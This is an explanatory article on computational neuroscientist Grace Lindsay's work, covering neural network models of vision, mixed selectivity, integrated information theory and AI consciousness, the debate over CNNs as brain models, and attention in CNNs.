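# Grace Lindsay on brains, neural networks and indicators of AI consciousness

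## Lindsay's career, her book and the basic ideas

Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist at New York University (NYU), studies the brain by building mathematical models of it. Most of her models are artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units whose connection strengths are set by training. She uses them to study vision and attention, and she has also asked what it would take to explain how such a network works. In 2023 she co-authored a report on whether AI systems could be conscious.

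As an undergraduate in neuroscience and philosophy at the University of Pittsburgh, Lindsay thought computational neuroscientists saw the brain as a modern computer, an idea she found ridiculous, according to Stories of WiN's profile *Dr. Grace Lindsay*. She changed her mind after a talk by the mathematician Brent Doiron, who wrote equations for single neurons and joined them into circuits. "We do actually need math to understand the brain," she told Pitt Magazine in *Math on the Mind* (2023). According to The Transmitter's profile *Grace Lindsay*, she spent a year in Freiburg, took her doctorate with Ken Miller at Columbia University, and then held a fellowship at University College London. She opened the Lindsay Lab at NYU in autumn 2022. She also co-hosted the podcast *Unsupervised Thinking* and helped to organise Neuromatch Academy, an online summer school in computational neuroscience.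 In separate research, she applies computer vision to climate change. One project tracks rooftop solar panels in Puerto Rico from satellite images, she told Faculty Advance in *Grace Lindsay*.

### Why neuroscience needs mathematics

*Models of the Mind* (2021) is Lindsay's history of her field for general readers. Its thesis is that the brain "cannot be understood through words alone", as she put it in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's announcement, *Modelling the mind with mathematics* (2021). But she writes that some biologists find mathematics both too complex and too simple to be of much use (passage reprinted in Aftab, 2023, *A spherical cow in a vacuum*).

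The charge of excessive simplicity is partly fair, and her first chapter takes its title from an old joke about it. A farmer asks a physicist why his cow gives no milk, and the physicist begins by assuming a spherical cow. Lindsay thinks the core problem of modelling in biology is choosing what to leave out. A model can be false in most respects and still answer a question if the missing details don't affect the answer.

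Lindsay argues that the risk is worth taking because unaided intuition fails even for very simple systems. In a New Books Network podcast interview, transcribed in Podchaser's *Grace Lindsay, "Models of the Mind"* (2025), she gives the example of two neurons, one that excites the other and is inhibited by it. It is hard to work out in words how they will behave under a steady input, but a little arithmetic settles it. Suppose the excitatory neuron's activity at each step is the input, 1, minus the inhibitory neuron's previous activity, and the inhibitory neuron copies the excitatory neuron's previous activity. If both start at 0, the excitatory neuron's activity runs 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on indefinitely, so a constant input produces a rhythm. If the inhibition is half as strong, the rhythm dies away and both neurons settle at two-thirds.

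Brains consist almost entirely of such loops, with vastly more parts, and even a complete wiring diagram would not remove the difficulty. Lindsay gives the example of Eve Marder's work on a small circuit that controls digestion in lobsters. Neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond, can make the same circuit produce quite different rhythms, and lobsters with different connections can produce the same rhythm.

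She is just as interested in the limits of borrowed mathematics. Information theory treats a nerve somewhat like a telephone wire, which should deliver a message intact, and the comparison has taught neuroscientists a good deal about how neurons encode signals. But a brain also has to turn its inputs into something different. In a review for the IMA, *Models of the Mind*, Alasdair Hunter interprets the book as concluding that further progress will need mathematics developed for the intricacies of biology.

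### The artificial neuron and the perceptron

The artificial neuron is a greatly simplified model of a real neuron, but it has proved extremely useful. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the total through a nonlinear function. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 1 and the weights are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3, the weighted sum is 0.8 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the nonlinear function is a threshold at 0.4, the unit outputs 1. Marcus (2003) describes this threshold rule and a smoother alternative, the sigmoid. A common version of the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns 0.5 into about 0.62. Without a nonlinear function, stacking units in layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

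The weights determine the unit's tuning, which is how strongly it responds to one kind of stimulus compared with others. Researchers find the tuning of a visual neuron in an animal by recording from it while showing the animal pictures on a screen. They look for the picture that makes the neuron fire most, then check that the firing drops as they alter the picture.

*Models of the Mind* describes the perceptron, an early network that could find good weights without a person choosing them. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed it in the late 1950s. His learning rule, which KubeDojo's *The Perceptron* summarises, changes the weights only when the unit's output is wrong. It raises the weights of the active inputs if the unit stays off when it should be on, and lowers them if the unit comes on when it should be off. If the unit above should have stayed off, lowering the weights of its two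 active inputs by 0.1 gives 0.7 and −0.4. The sum falls to 0.3, and the unit now stays below its threshold. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that, if any set of weights solves the task, repeated corrections will reach a solution in a finite number of steps.

For some very simple tasks, no such weights exist. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the unit should switch on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*. With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* cannot be below 0. Each input alone must switch the unit on, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. Their sum is then greater than 2*t* and, since *t* is not negative, also greater than *t*, so the unit switches on when both inputs are on, although it should stay off. If the four cases are plotted as the corners of a square, no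 straight line separates the "on" cases from the "off" cases.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out limits of this kind in their book *Perceptrons* (1969), and neural networks went out of favour. Papert later told the episode as a mock fairy tale in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, casting himself and Minsky as the huntsman sent to kill Snow White. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* attributes the decline to institutional change as well as mathematics, so the usual account, which blames a single toy problem, is too simple.

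An extra layer of units removes the obstacle. One hidden unit switches on when at least one input is on, another switches on only when both are, and the output unit subtracts "both" from "at least one", which gives "exclusive or". Researchers lacked a good way to train the hidden units, since Rosenblatt's rule corrects only the connections to the output. Backpropagation, which became widely known in the 1980s, solved this problem by working backwards from the error at the output, calculating how much each weight in each layer contributed to it, and adjusting them all.

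### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Like the hidden unit that responds only to a pair of inputs, many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to combinations of variables rather than to a single one. This region behind the forehead supports rule-following and switching between tasks. A neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, or just mixed selectivity, when the effect of one variable on its firing depends on another, so that adding up their separate effects cannot reproduce its responses. For example, a neuron might fire for a picture of a shoe only during a memory test. Such neurons are useful for the same reason as hidden units. They allow a simple downstream unit, which can only separate its inputs with a straight line, to link the same picture to different actions in different contexts.

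Earlier theorists had shown that random wiring produces some mixed selectivity without learning. During her doctorate, Lindsay investigated whether it produces enough. In *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties* (2017), Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues analysed existing recordings from two monkeys. On each trial, the monkey saw two different pictures in sequence, drawn from a set of four, and had to remember them. In some blocks it then judged whether a second sequence matched; in others it used its eyes to select the two pictures in the right order. Four possible first pictures, three possible second pictures and two tasks make 24 conditions. Of the 248 recorded neurons, 90 had enough trials and activity for the analysis.

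Of the 90 neurons, 77 showed pure selectivity, meaning that the task, the first picture or the second picture had a reliable effect on its own. Mixed selectivity appeared in 46, and nearly all of these also showed pure selectivity.

The team then tried to reproduce this pattern with a two-layer network. Groups of on-off input units represented the two tasks and each picture in each position. Each of the 90 model neurons received randomly weighted connections from a random quarter of the inputs and passed the noisy sum through a sigmoid. When the threshold gave the right amount of pure selectivity, the network had too little mixed selectivity, its responses varied too little across conditions, and its neurons' preferences clustered less than those of real neurons. Other thresholds or a wider spread of weights improved some measures, but no setting matched all of them.

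Adding a simple form of Hebbian learning brought the model much closer to the monkey data. Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. Lindsay and her co-authors simplified this by strengthening the connections from the input groups already most strongly connected to a neuron, since those groups are the most likely to make it fire. Each learning step raised the weights from a neuron's three strongest groups by 20 per cent, then rescaled all its weights to keep the total constant. After six steps, 25 per cent of the model neurons had only pure selectivity, 4 per cent only mixed and 16 per cent neither. The figures for the monkeys were about 36, 1 and 13 per cent. A stricter rule, which forced each neuron to draw on different variables, eventually gave nearly every neuron mixed selectivity, far more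 than in the data. That rule is also less biologically plausible because it needs information about what each input represents.

The paper uses a simplified neuron to explain why favouring a few inputs makes neurons more sensitive to combinations. In a made-up example, there are two variables with two values each. The values of one variable have weights 0.2 and 0.5, and those of the other have 0.1 and 0.9, so the four possible conditions produce total inputs of 0.3, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.4. With a threshold between 0.6 and 1.1, the neuron fires whenever the 0.9 input is on, which is pure selectivity. With a threshold between 1.1 and 1.4, it fires for only one combination, which is mixed selectivity. Noise acts like a jitter in the threshold, so selectivity withstands more noise when the gap between these totals is wider. The gap is 0.5 for pure selectivity and 0.3 for mixed. Lindsay and colleagues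 calculate that, with random weights, pure selectivity has the wider gap about 59 per cent of the time. If the two largest weights in the example are increased by a fifth and the weights are then rescaled, the gap for mixed selectivity grows to 0.34, while the gap for pure selectivity stays at about 0.50.

Learning also helped a linear classifier judge from the model neurons' activity whether the two pictures were the same, a problem with the same structure as "exclusive or". The classifier did poorly with the random network and substantially better after learning.

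The recordings came from animals that already knew the tasks, so the fit shows only that Hebbian learning could have produced these responses. A direct test would track neurons through training. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) described an early version of the model in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* and predicted that, during training, fitting the neurons would require more rewiring as the animal's performance improved.

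### Grand unified theories and consciousness

That model concerns one brain region and a few measurable properties. The last chapter of *Models of the Mind* covers "grand unified theories" of the brain, which are meant to explain much more, and one of them is a theory of consciousness. Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system.

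Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, is an attempt to describe consciousness with an equation. As Lindsay (2021) explains in the extract *Grand unified theories of consciousness*, Tononi started from introspection rather than the brain. He took five features of experience as axioms, including that experience exists, that it has multiple parts and that it appears as a whole. He then translated these into mathematical requirements on a system. The result is a number, phi, which measures how thoroughly the system integrates information. According to the theory, a system with a higher phi is more conscious, whether it is a brain, a computer or a rock.

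Nobody can calculate phi for a brain, because the calculation involves comparing the whole system with versions of it cut into parts, and there are too many possible cuts. Even the 302 neurons of a tiny roundworm can be divided into two groups in about 10^90 ways. Researchers use approximations instead, and these fit some of what we know about unconsciousness, since neurons communicate less effectively during sleep and phi should therefore fall. But the theory also implies that a thermostat has a small amount of experience, and that some very simple devices, suitably built, would have far more phi than a human brain.

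Many scientists and philosophers take those implications as a reason for doubt. Lindsay also reports the criticism that Tononi could have chosen other axioms and other ways to turn them into mathematics. If the starting points are arbitrary, it is unclear why anyone should accept the surprising conclusions. She presents most of these objections as other people's, though Hunter, in a review, takes the chapter to suggest that the theories of consciousness in it are unsatisfactory. She is also wary of how the theory gains its following. In an informal survey in 2018, IIT came fourth among consciousness scientists, behind two rival theories and "other", but first among non-experts who felt able to answer. She remarks that the theory looks well founded to outsiders partly because it has hard mathematics behind it. This is a useful warning in a book that argues for mathematics in neuroscience,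 because stating a claim precisely in an equation does not justify its assumptions.

Still, she calls the attempt to study consciousness in an orderly, scientific way a step in the right direction. She quotes the physicist Scott Aaronson, a harsh critic of IIT, who ranks it near the top of mathematical theories of consciousness because it is definite enough to be wrong. She was similarly tolerant when she moderated a discussion for The Transmitter, *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?* In her introduction, she suggests that a science as young as neuroscience may benefit from ideas that nobody can test directly. The discussion covered the free energy principle, a proposal that everything the brain does serves to reduce a single quantity related to surprise, and the participants came to prefer the word "framework" to "theory" for such ideas. Lindsay asked them how a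 researcher can tell in advance which of two untestable theories is more likely to inspire experiments that lead to a testable one.

IIT also conflicts with computational functionalism, an assumption behind much discussion of conscious machines. On this view, performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, so a silicon system could be conscious if it computed what a conscious brain computes. In IIT, consciousness depends on the machine's physical organisation, so two computers running the same program could differ in phi. According to Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, IIT nonetheless implies that some current AI systems are already at least slightly conscious, and that engineers could easily design systems with as much consciousness as they liked.

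## When a neural network counts as a model of the brain

Lindsay's main example of a successful brain model is the convolutional neural network (CNN), an artificial neural network for images that applies the same small filters at every location, layer after layer. In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, Lindsay (2020) reviews the evidence that CNNs resemble the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas (V1, V2, V4 and IT) that supports object recognition.

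Lindsay starts by distinguishing two kinds of model. A functional model only has to produce the same outputs as the real system from the same inputs. A program that labelled photographs as well as people do would be a functional model of object recognition, however it worked. A mechanistic model must also have parts that correspond to the real system's physical parts. Lindsay defends CNNs as mechanistic models, so she needs evidence that their layers correspond to areas of the ventral stream.

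### From the visual cortex to the CNN

Some of the correspondence between the network and the brain comes from the network's design. In the mid-twentieth century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats and found two main types of cell. A simple cell fires most for a bar at a particular angle in a particular place. A complex cell also prefers an angle, but it responds just as strongly to a bar in any of several nearby places. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that a complex cell probably receives input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions.

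In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima turned this idea into a working model, the Neocognitron. Its "S-cells" apply one grid of weights at every location in the image, so a sheet of them detects the same feature in different places. Each "C-cell" combines the outputs of several S-cells from one sheet. The C-cells feed another layer of S-cells, and the pattern repeats, which makes the Neocognitron a model of the whole ventral stream as well as V1.

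Modern CNNs use much the same operations. In convolution, the network slides a small filter across the image, multiplies the pixels at each position by the filter's weights and adds up the results. The sums form a "feature map", and the network sets any negative values in it to zero. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the map. If a filter for vertical edges gives 0, 3, 1 and 0 in a two-by-two patch, pooling passes on the 3, wherever in the patch it appears. The pooled unit therefore tolerates small shifts in position, as a complex cell does. After several rounds of convolution and pooling, the final layers produce a score for each category of object.

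A small CNN trained with backpropagation could read handwritten digits by 1989. The method became popular in 2012, when the eight-layer AlexNet far outperformed earlier systems at sorting photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet challenge. Lindsay thinks this showed that the features neuroscientists had found in the visual system could support vision, given enough data and a suitable learning algorithm.

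### Comparing a network with a brain

Designers built this resemblance into CNNs, so it isn't evidence that a trained CNN works as the brain does. Lindsay requires that the network also match the brain in ways that nobody engineered. Researchers mostly check this with one of two methods.

One method uses regression to predict the responses of real neurons from the activity of artificial units. Researchers show the same pictures to an animal and to a trained CNN, and record the responses of a neuron and of all the units in one layer. They use some of the pictures to find the weighted sum of the units' activity that best reproduces the neuron's responses, then keep those weights fixed and predict its responses to the other pictures. This last step is essential because, with enough units, a weighted sum can fit almost any set of responses.

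An influential 2014 study of macaques found that networks better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in V4 and IT. The last layer predicted IT best and the layer before it predicted V4 best, so the order of the layers matched the order of the brain areas. Later studies found a similar match using human brain scans.

The other method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares how two systems group the same pictures. Suppose two neurons fire at rates of 10 and 2 for a cat, 9 and 3 for a dog, and 1 and 8 for a car. A simple way to measure the difference between two pictures is to add the changes in the two rates. This gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the cat and the dog, 8 + 5 = 13 for the dog and the car, and 9 + 6 = 15 for the cat and the car. Researchers calculate the same differences for each network and check whether they agree with those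 from the neurons.

| Pair of pictures | Brain | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Dog and car | 13 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Cat and car | 15 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Network A's differences have the same order as the brain's, so their rank correlation is 1. Network B's have the reverse order, so their rank correlation with the brain's is −1. The networks can have any number of units, since RSA compares only the lists of differences. Real studies use many more pictures and often measure the difference between two patterns of activity as 1 minus their correlation.

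RSA can compare almost any kinds of data, including people's judgements of similarity, and it analyses a whole population of neurons at once. Regression usually analyses one neuron at a time, but it can give more weight to the more relevant units. Lindsay warns that both methods need careful interpretation.

A more demanding test is to use a CNN to control real neurons. Researchers have used CNNs to design pictures that should make a particular neuron fire as much as possible. The pictures looked unnatural and unlike anything in the network's training set, yet they made the neurons fire above their normal rates. Lindsay takes this as further evidence that CNNs capture something fundamental about visual processing.

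### Where the match breaks down

The review also lists many mismatches. CNNs tend to confuse the same categories of object as people and monkeys do, but they do not predict which individual images people and monkeys will find difficult. Noise, blur and partly hidden objects usually reduce CNNs' accuracy more than people's. Training on one kind of degradation helps with that kind but not with new ones. CNNs also rely too much on texture and too little on shape. In a battery of tests based on findings about human and animal perception, they resembled biological vision on about half. They also match rodent brains much less closely than primate brains.

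A CNN also copies the same filter to every location, whereas the brain must develop its feature detectors separately in each place. One artificial unit can excite some units and inhibit others, but the connections between visual areas come almost entirely from excitatory neurons. Many neuroscientists also doubt that the brain learns by backpropagation. Lindsay replies that missing details make a model abstract, not necessarily poor, and that backpropagation can simply be a way to fit the model's parameters.

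That reply works for a detail that doesn't affect the behaviour under study. It is less convincing for the network's reliance on texture, which is a difference in how it recognises objects, the very behaviour the model should explain. Lindsay treats such failures as directions for research.

Some mismatches may also reflect an unfair comparison. A standard CNN is feedforward, meaning signals pass through it once from input to output, so it corresponds only to the first moments of human vision. Lindsay therefore recommends comparing it with people who see each picture very briefly.

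### Does the training objective matter?

Lindsay sees great value in changing a model and observing whether it fits the brain better or worse. For example, neurons in the retina prefer light or dark spots, and a preference for angles becomes dominant only in V1. Ordinary CNNs respond to angles from the first layer. When researchers restricted a network's early connections, as the optic nerve does, units in the early layers preferred spots and a preference for angles appeared only in later layers. The same order in the brain may therefore result from the bottleneck at the optic nerve.

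Researchers can also vary a network's training. Rodents use vision to move around and find things, so training a network to label photographs may give it the wrong goal. *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021) compared training objectives using a virtual rodent that Josh Merel and others had built. Through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, the rodent had learned to crawl out of a bowl, jump over gaps, find orbs in a maze, and tap an orb twice with the right delay.

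The team trained other networks with the same architecture as the CNN that processed the rodent's view, using images from the same viewpoint. Four used supervised learning, in which the network learns from correct answers, to predict the reward, the current task, the rodent's orientation, or all three. Three used unsupervised learning, which needs no labels. Two of these learned to compress and reconstruct images, and the third, a contrastive network, learned to judge whether two images were consecutive.

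When the team compared the networks' responses to 2,048 test images using RSA, the reinforcement-trained network differed most from the others. Its units were also more selective. The team measured selectivity with a sparsity score,

s = [1 − (Σr)² / (n Σr²)] / (1 − 1/n),

where *r* is a unit's response to each of *n* images. A unit that responds equally to four images scores 0, since (Σr)² and n Σr² are then both 16. A unit that responds to only one of the four scores 1.

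The reinforcement-trained network also used more varied patterns of activity. In its final layer, 22 independent patterns accounted for 85 per cent of the variation, compared with between about 1 and 11 for the other trained networks. This may have been because the rodent's movements have 38 dimensions. To check, the team trained new networks to predict the rodent's next action. Networks given only visual input did this poorly, and a network that also received information about the rodent's body learned not to use vision at all. The rodent's visual system therefore seems to guide longer-term goals more than immediate movements.

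The team then compared all the networks with recordings from five visual areas in mice. The reinforcement-trained network, the contrastive network and the network that predicted reward gave the best matches overall. A single layer of the reinforcement-trained network gave the highest match for every area. This only partly supports that network as a mechanistic model, because ideally early layers would best match early areas and later layers would best match later areas. The team also had only one reinforcement-trained network but three copies of each of the others, and some individual contrastive networks did better in particular comparisons.

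In related work, no single type of network is clearly the best model of the visual system. Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Predict Visual Responses in the Brain*, trained networks to play a 3D computer game and compared them with primate vision. These networks predicted responses in V1 and V2 about as well as a supervised network did, but were worse in higher areas. The talk abstract *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, on the World Wide seminar site, reports that the best models for mice were shallow networks with low-resolution input and contrastive training. A more recent benchmark, *Mouse vs. AI* (2025), gives mice and artificial agents the same foraging task. It scores the agents on how well they perform under altered visual conditions, and uses regression to test how well their visual networks predict mouse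 brain activity.

### Does the anatomy matter?

People can recognise a clear picture after a 20-millisecond glimpse, but they need longer for a degraded one. Neuroscientists think the extra time lets recurrent connections help. These connections can be lateral, linking neurons within one area, or feedback, running from a later area to an earlier one.

Lindsay, Mrsic-Flogel and Sahani (2022), in *Bio-inspired neural networks implement different recurrent visual processing strategies than task-trained ones*, tested whether feedback and lateral connections do different jobs. They trained a small CNN to recognise clean handwritten digits, froze its weights and added recurrence in four ways, two of them inspired by biology. In "predictive feedback", the second layer reconstructs what the first layer's activity would be for a clean image, and the network adds this reconstruction to the first layer's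 real activity. In "surround suppression", lateral connections let units inhibit others a short distance away. The other two versions used feedback or lateral connections trained by backpropagation to classify degraded digits.

All four versions improved recognition of degraded digits, while random recurrent connections did not. But their anatomy did not predict how they worked. One task-trained network used feedback and the other used lateral connections, yet they behaved more like each other than like the biologically inspired networks that shared their anatomy. They coped with the same kinds of degradation, often made the same mistakes and changed the first layer's activity in similar ways.

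Predictive feedback made the first layer's response to a noisy digit more like its response to a clean one, and this improved the later layers' responses too. Surprisingly, in the task-trained networks, the first layer's response mostly became less like its response to a clean digit, yet the later layers' responses became more like theirs. Since recurrence acted only on the first layer, the improvement in later layers must have come from changes in the first. This matters because neuroscientists had taken a similar improvement in the brain's later visual areas as evidence that recurrence within those areas caused it.

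The team looked for the two strategies in brain scans of five people who had viewed blurred and clear pictures. One person's data supported predictive feedback reasonably strongly, and no one's data strongly supported the task-trained strategy. This evidence is weak because such scans are noisy and too slow to follow recurrence well.

Lindsay and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training. That would be a problem for the common practice of training different architectures in the same way to learn what each brain structure does. However, they used a small network and a narrow task, and they suggest richer tasks might reveal a difference between lateral and feedback connections.

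### The dispute over deep networks and human vision

The recurrent networks all produced the same broad improvement by different means. Critics of deep neural networks, which have many layers, see the same problem throughout the field. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) borrow the example of a digital clock, which can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock although their mechanisms have nothing in common. Similarly, a network could predict neurons' activity or human errors without working as the brain does.

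Bowers and colleagues particularly object to benchmarks such as Brain-Score, which ranks models by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. In a typical set of photographs, faces share colours and textures as well as a shape, so researchers can't tell from a good score which of these the network used. One experiment in Brain-Score compared photographs with line drawings to isolate the role of shape, but the benchmark averages the results across conditions, which removes the comparison. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one feature at a time and to run "severe" tests, which a model would probably fail if it were wrong in a relevant way. They argue that, by that standard, deep networks account for almost no findings from psychology.

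Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes one such test. After people and a network learn to classify figures, the experimenters keep a figure's parts but swap their positions, so that the part that was above is now below. People then classify the figure differently, but the network does not. The blog also quotes critics who say severe tests are scarce because peer review rewards studies that emphasise similarities between networks and people.

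Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested the comparison methods themselves in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They replaced the brain with artificial networks whose architecture they knew, then checked whether they could identify that architecture from standard similarity scores. The results varied considerably and depended on factors such as the choice of images. This is a serious problem for treating a high score as evidence for a mechanistic model, because the scores were unreliable even when the correct architecture was among the candidates.

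The link between recognising objects well and resembling the brain may also be weakening. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, argue that networks depart further from human strategies as they become larger and more accurate. They think better training data and learning algorithms could correct this.

Lindsay was one of fifteen researchers who signed *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a reply to Bowers and colleagues. The researchers accept that current networks fail to explain many psychological findings. But they point out that a suitable artificial neural network can approximate any dynamical system, so the failure of some networks cannot refute them all. They regard neural networks as a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, and each particular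 network as a hypothesis that an experiment can reject.

They also argue that a good model should do well on both benchmarks and controlled experiments. Benchmarks cover natural conditions but may not distinguish between mechanisms. Controlled experiments can answer precise questions, though they may miss what makes real-world vision difficult. They still defend calling neural networks the "current best" models of human vision, because a network can take any image and make a definite prediction about it, which most verbal theories cannot do.

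Lindsay also co-authored a longer defence, *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023). It draws on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme has a core of assumptions surrounded by a "belt" of hypotheses that researchers test and replace. When planets strayed from their predicted orbits, astronomers at first kept Newton's laws and looked for an unseen planet. Similarly, researchers responded to the discovery that CNNs rely on texture by developing training methods that favour shape. On this view, the programme is worth pursuing as long as its failures keep leading to new predictions and some of these turn out to be correct.

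The reply convincingly answers anyone who thinks the failures of today's networks discredit the whole approach. But it means that a high score for one network is not evidence for neural networks in general, because a language can express false hypotheses as easily as true ones. It also does not solve the problem that Han and colleagues found, because a programme that advances by comparing models needs comparisons that can identify the right one.

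One promising answer, which Golan and colleagues mention, is to use "controversial stimuli", inputs chosen because the models disagree about them. Evelina Fedorenko and Eghbal Hosseini tried this with language models, according to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?*. The models matched human data for sentences on which the models agreed, but none matched human responses to the sentences on which they disagreed, so ordinary test sentences could have hidden the failure.

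The disagreement has continued. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the neuroscientist Jenelle Feather said that today's networks resemble parts of the brain much more closely than any earlier models. Mac Shine, another neuroscientist, thought it more sensible to treat them as a different kind of information processor that is interesting in its own right. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval (2026) argues that a generic deep network with few theoretical constraints doesn't properly represent what it is meant to model, partly because researchers don't interpret its parts. This objection applies less to CNNs when researchers follow Lindsay's approach, because she specifies which parts of the network stand for which parts of the visual system.

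### What neuroscience and AI can offer each other

In 2019 Lindsay joined Blake Richards and many others in proposing a deep learning framework for neuroscience. They argued that neuroscientists should explain brain function through a network's architecture, its learning algorithm and the objective it learns to meet, and put less emphasis on describing what individual neurons do. Her studies of the virtual rodent and of recurrence fit this approach because they test the effects of changing the objective or the architecture.

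At a workshop at NYU in March 2023, Lindsay proposed merging the study of brains and artificial networks into one field, "neural systems understanding". She thought neuroscience would gain the most. "The field that I come from, in my opinion, is not delivering," she said, The Transmitter reported. She had expected neuroscientists to be able to help developers understand artificial neural systems, but after more than a century neuroscience still had no general theory of the brain.

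Lindsay sees practical uses for networks even where they are imperfect models. A blue coffee cup and a blue flower can look almost the same pixel by pixel, and only a late layer of a network separates them. Researchers can use such a layer to describe the pictures, then look for a similar description in the brain. Networks could also help find patterns in data from less controlled experiments, in which researchers record the behaviour and eye movements of a mouse as it runs around freely.

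Researchers can also use artificial networks to test neuroscience's methods, because they can observe and alter every unit. In the talk *Analyzing artificial neural networks to understand the brain*, Lindsay proposed taking a wide range of the tools neuroscientists use on brain recordings and trying them on artificial networks. Her work on attention had already given her a reason to doubt one of the most familiar tools, measuring a unit's tuning, because tuning was a poor guide to the unit's role in the network.

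## Attention, and what counts as explaining a network

Feature-based attention is attention to a property or category, such as a colour or "toasters", wherever it appears in view. It helps people find things without changing the image that reaches their eyes, so the improvement must come from the brain. Neuroscientists have recorded many changes in the brain during this kind of attention, but they can't easily tell from recordings which ones improve performance. In *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system*, Lindsay and Miller (2018) used a CNN, where they could make one change at a time and measure its effect.

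They tested the "feature similarity gain model" of the neuroscientists Treue and Martinez-Trujillo, in which attention multiplies each neuron's activity by an amount that depends on its tuning. Attending to red increases the activity of neurons that prefer red, across the whole visual field, and decreases the activity of those that prefer very different colours.

### The 2018 experiment

Lindsay and Miller used VGG-16, a CNN with 13 convolutional layers that could already sort photographs into a thousand categories. They replaced its final layer with 20 simple classifiers, each trained on ordinary photographs to detect one category, such as toasters, artichokes or wall clocks. They then tested the classifiers on two kinds of harder images. "Merged" images overlaid two photographs transparently, and "array" images showed four photographs in a grid. Half of the images contained the classifier's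 category, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Without attention, the classifiers scored 64.4 per cent on merged images and 55.6 per cent on arrays.

To add attention, the researchers first calculated a tuning value for each feature map and category. This is the map's average response to the category minus its average response to all the images, divided by the standard deviation of its responses. If a map's average response is 5 overall and 5.76 for toasters, with a standard deviation of 2, its tuning value for toasters is 0.38. Attention to toasters then multiplies the response of every unit in the map by

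1 + β × tuning value,

where β is the strength of attention. With β = 0.75, the multiplier is 1 + 0.75 × 0.38 = 1.285, a rise of 28.5 per cent. A map with a tuning value of −0.38 falls by the same percentage.

At the last convolutional layer, this raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on merged images, to roughly 83 per cent, and by 22.8 points on arrays, to roughly 78 per cent. The benefit was smaller at earlier layers. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the most effective strength for each category and layer. When attention was too strong, the classifiers reported many objects that weren't there. Reversing the sign of the tuning values reduced accuracy, so the benefit did not come from a general change in activity.

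The model needed changes in activity of roughly the size that neuroscientists observe. Matching published experiments, mostly on people, required raising β from about 0.37 without a specific cue to 0.51 with one. Multiplied by an average tuning value of 0.38, that rise of 0.14 changes activity by about 5 per cent. Recordings from motion-sensitive neurons in macaques had shown an average change of 7 per cent. But to reproduce the animals' improvement in one macaque study, the model needed a 12 per cent change, while neurons in V4 changed by only 3.6 per cent. Lindsay and Miller suggest that changes in other areas, or in how neurons' activity varies together, also contribute.

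### Tuning or gradients

Tuning describes what a unit responds to, but attention might work better if it targeted units by their effect on the answer. Lindsay and Miller measured this effect with gradient values, which show how a unit's activity should change to make the network more likely to give a particular answer. They calculated these values with backpropagation, working out how the error depends on each unit's activity instead of on each weight.

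A made-up example shows how tuning and gradient values can disagree. Suppose unit A responds to a toaster with 4, a padlock with 5 and an artichoke with 0, while unit B responds with 3, 1 and 0. The next layer calculates a "toaster score" of B − 0.5A, which gives 1 for the toaster, −1.5 for the padlock and 0 for the artichoke. A's response to the toaster is above its average of 3, so attention based on tuning would increase its activity. But A's gradient value for toasters is negative, because raising its activity by 1 lowers the toaster score by 0.5.

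Attention based on gradient values worked about as well as attention based on tuning in the last layers of VGG-16, and significantly better in the middle layers. Turning up the maps that prefer toasters in one layer does not necessarily turn up those that do in the next, so the effect of tuning-based attention fades through the network. This also explains why applying it to every layer at once was no better than applying it to one.

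The brain might therefore direct attention to the neurons that help with the current task, whatever their tuning. Recordings from a single brain area could easily mislead researchers about which neurons attention targets. When Lindsay and Miller applied gradient-based attention early in the network, activity in the final layer changed much as the feature similarity gain model predicts, so someone who recorded only from that layer could wrongly conclude that attention had targeted units by their tuning.

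They propose an experiment to distinguish between the two accounts. An animal sees two striped patterns that differ in angle and colour, and a cue indicates which angle to attend to. In one task the animal reports whether that angle is present, and in the other it reports the colour of the pattern with that angle. If attention follows tuning, it should change each neuron's activity in the same way in both tasks, because the cue is the same. If attention follows gradients, the changes should differ, because different neurons are useful for judging angle and colour. In the model, the gradient values for the two tasks were unrelated or slightly opposed.

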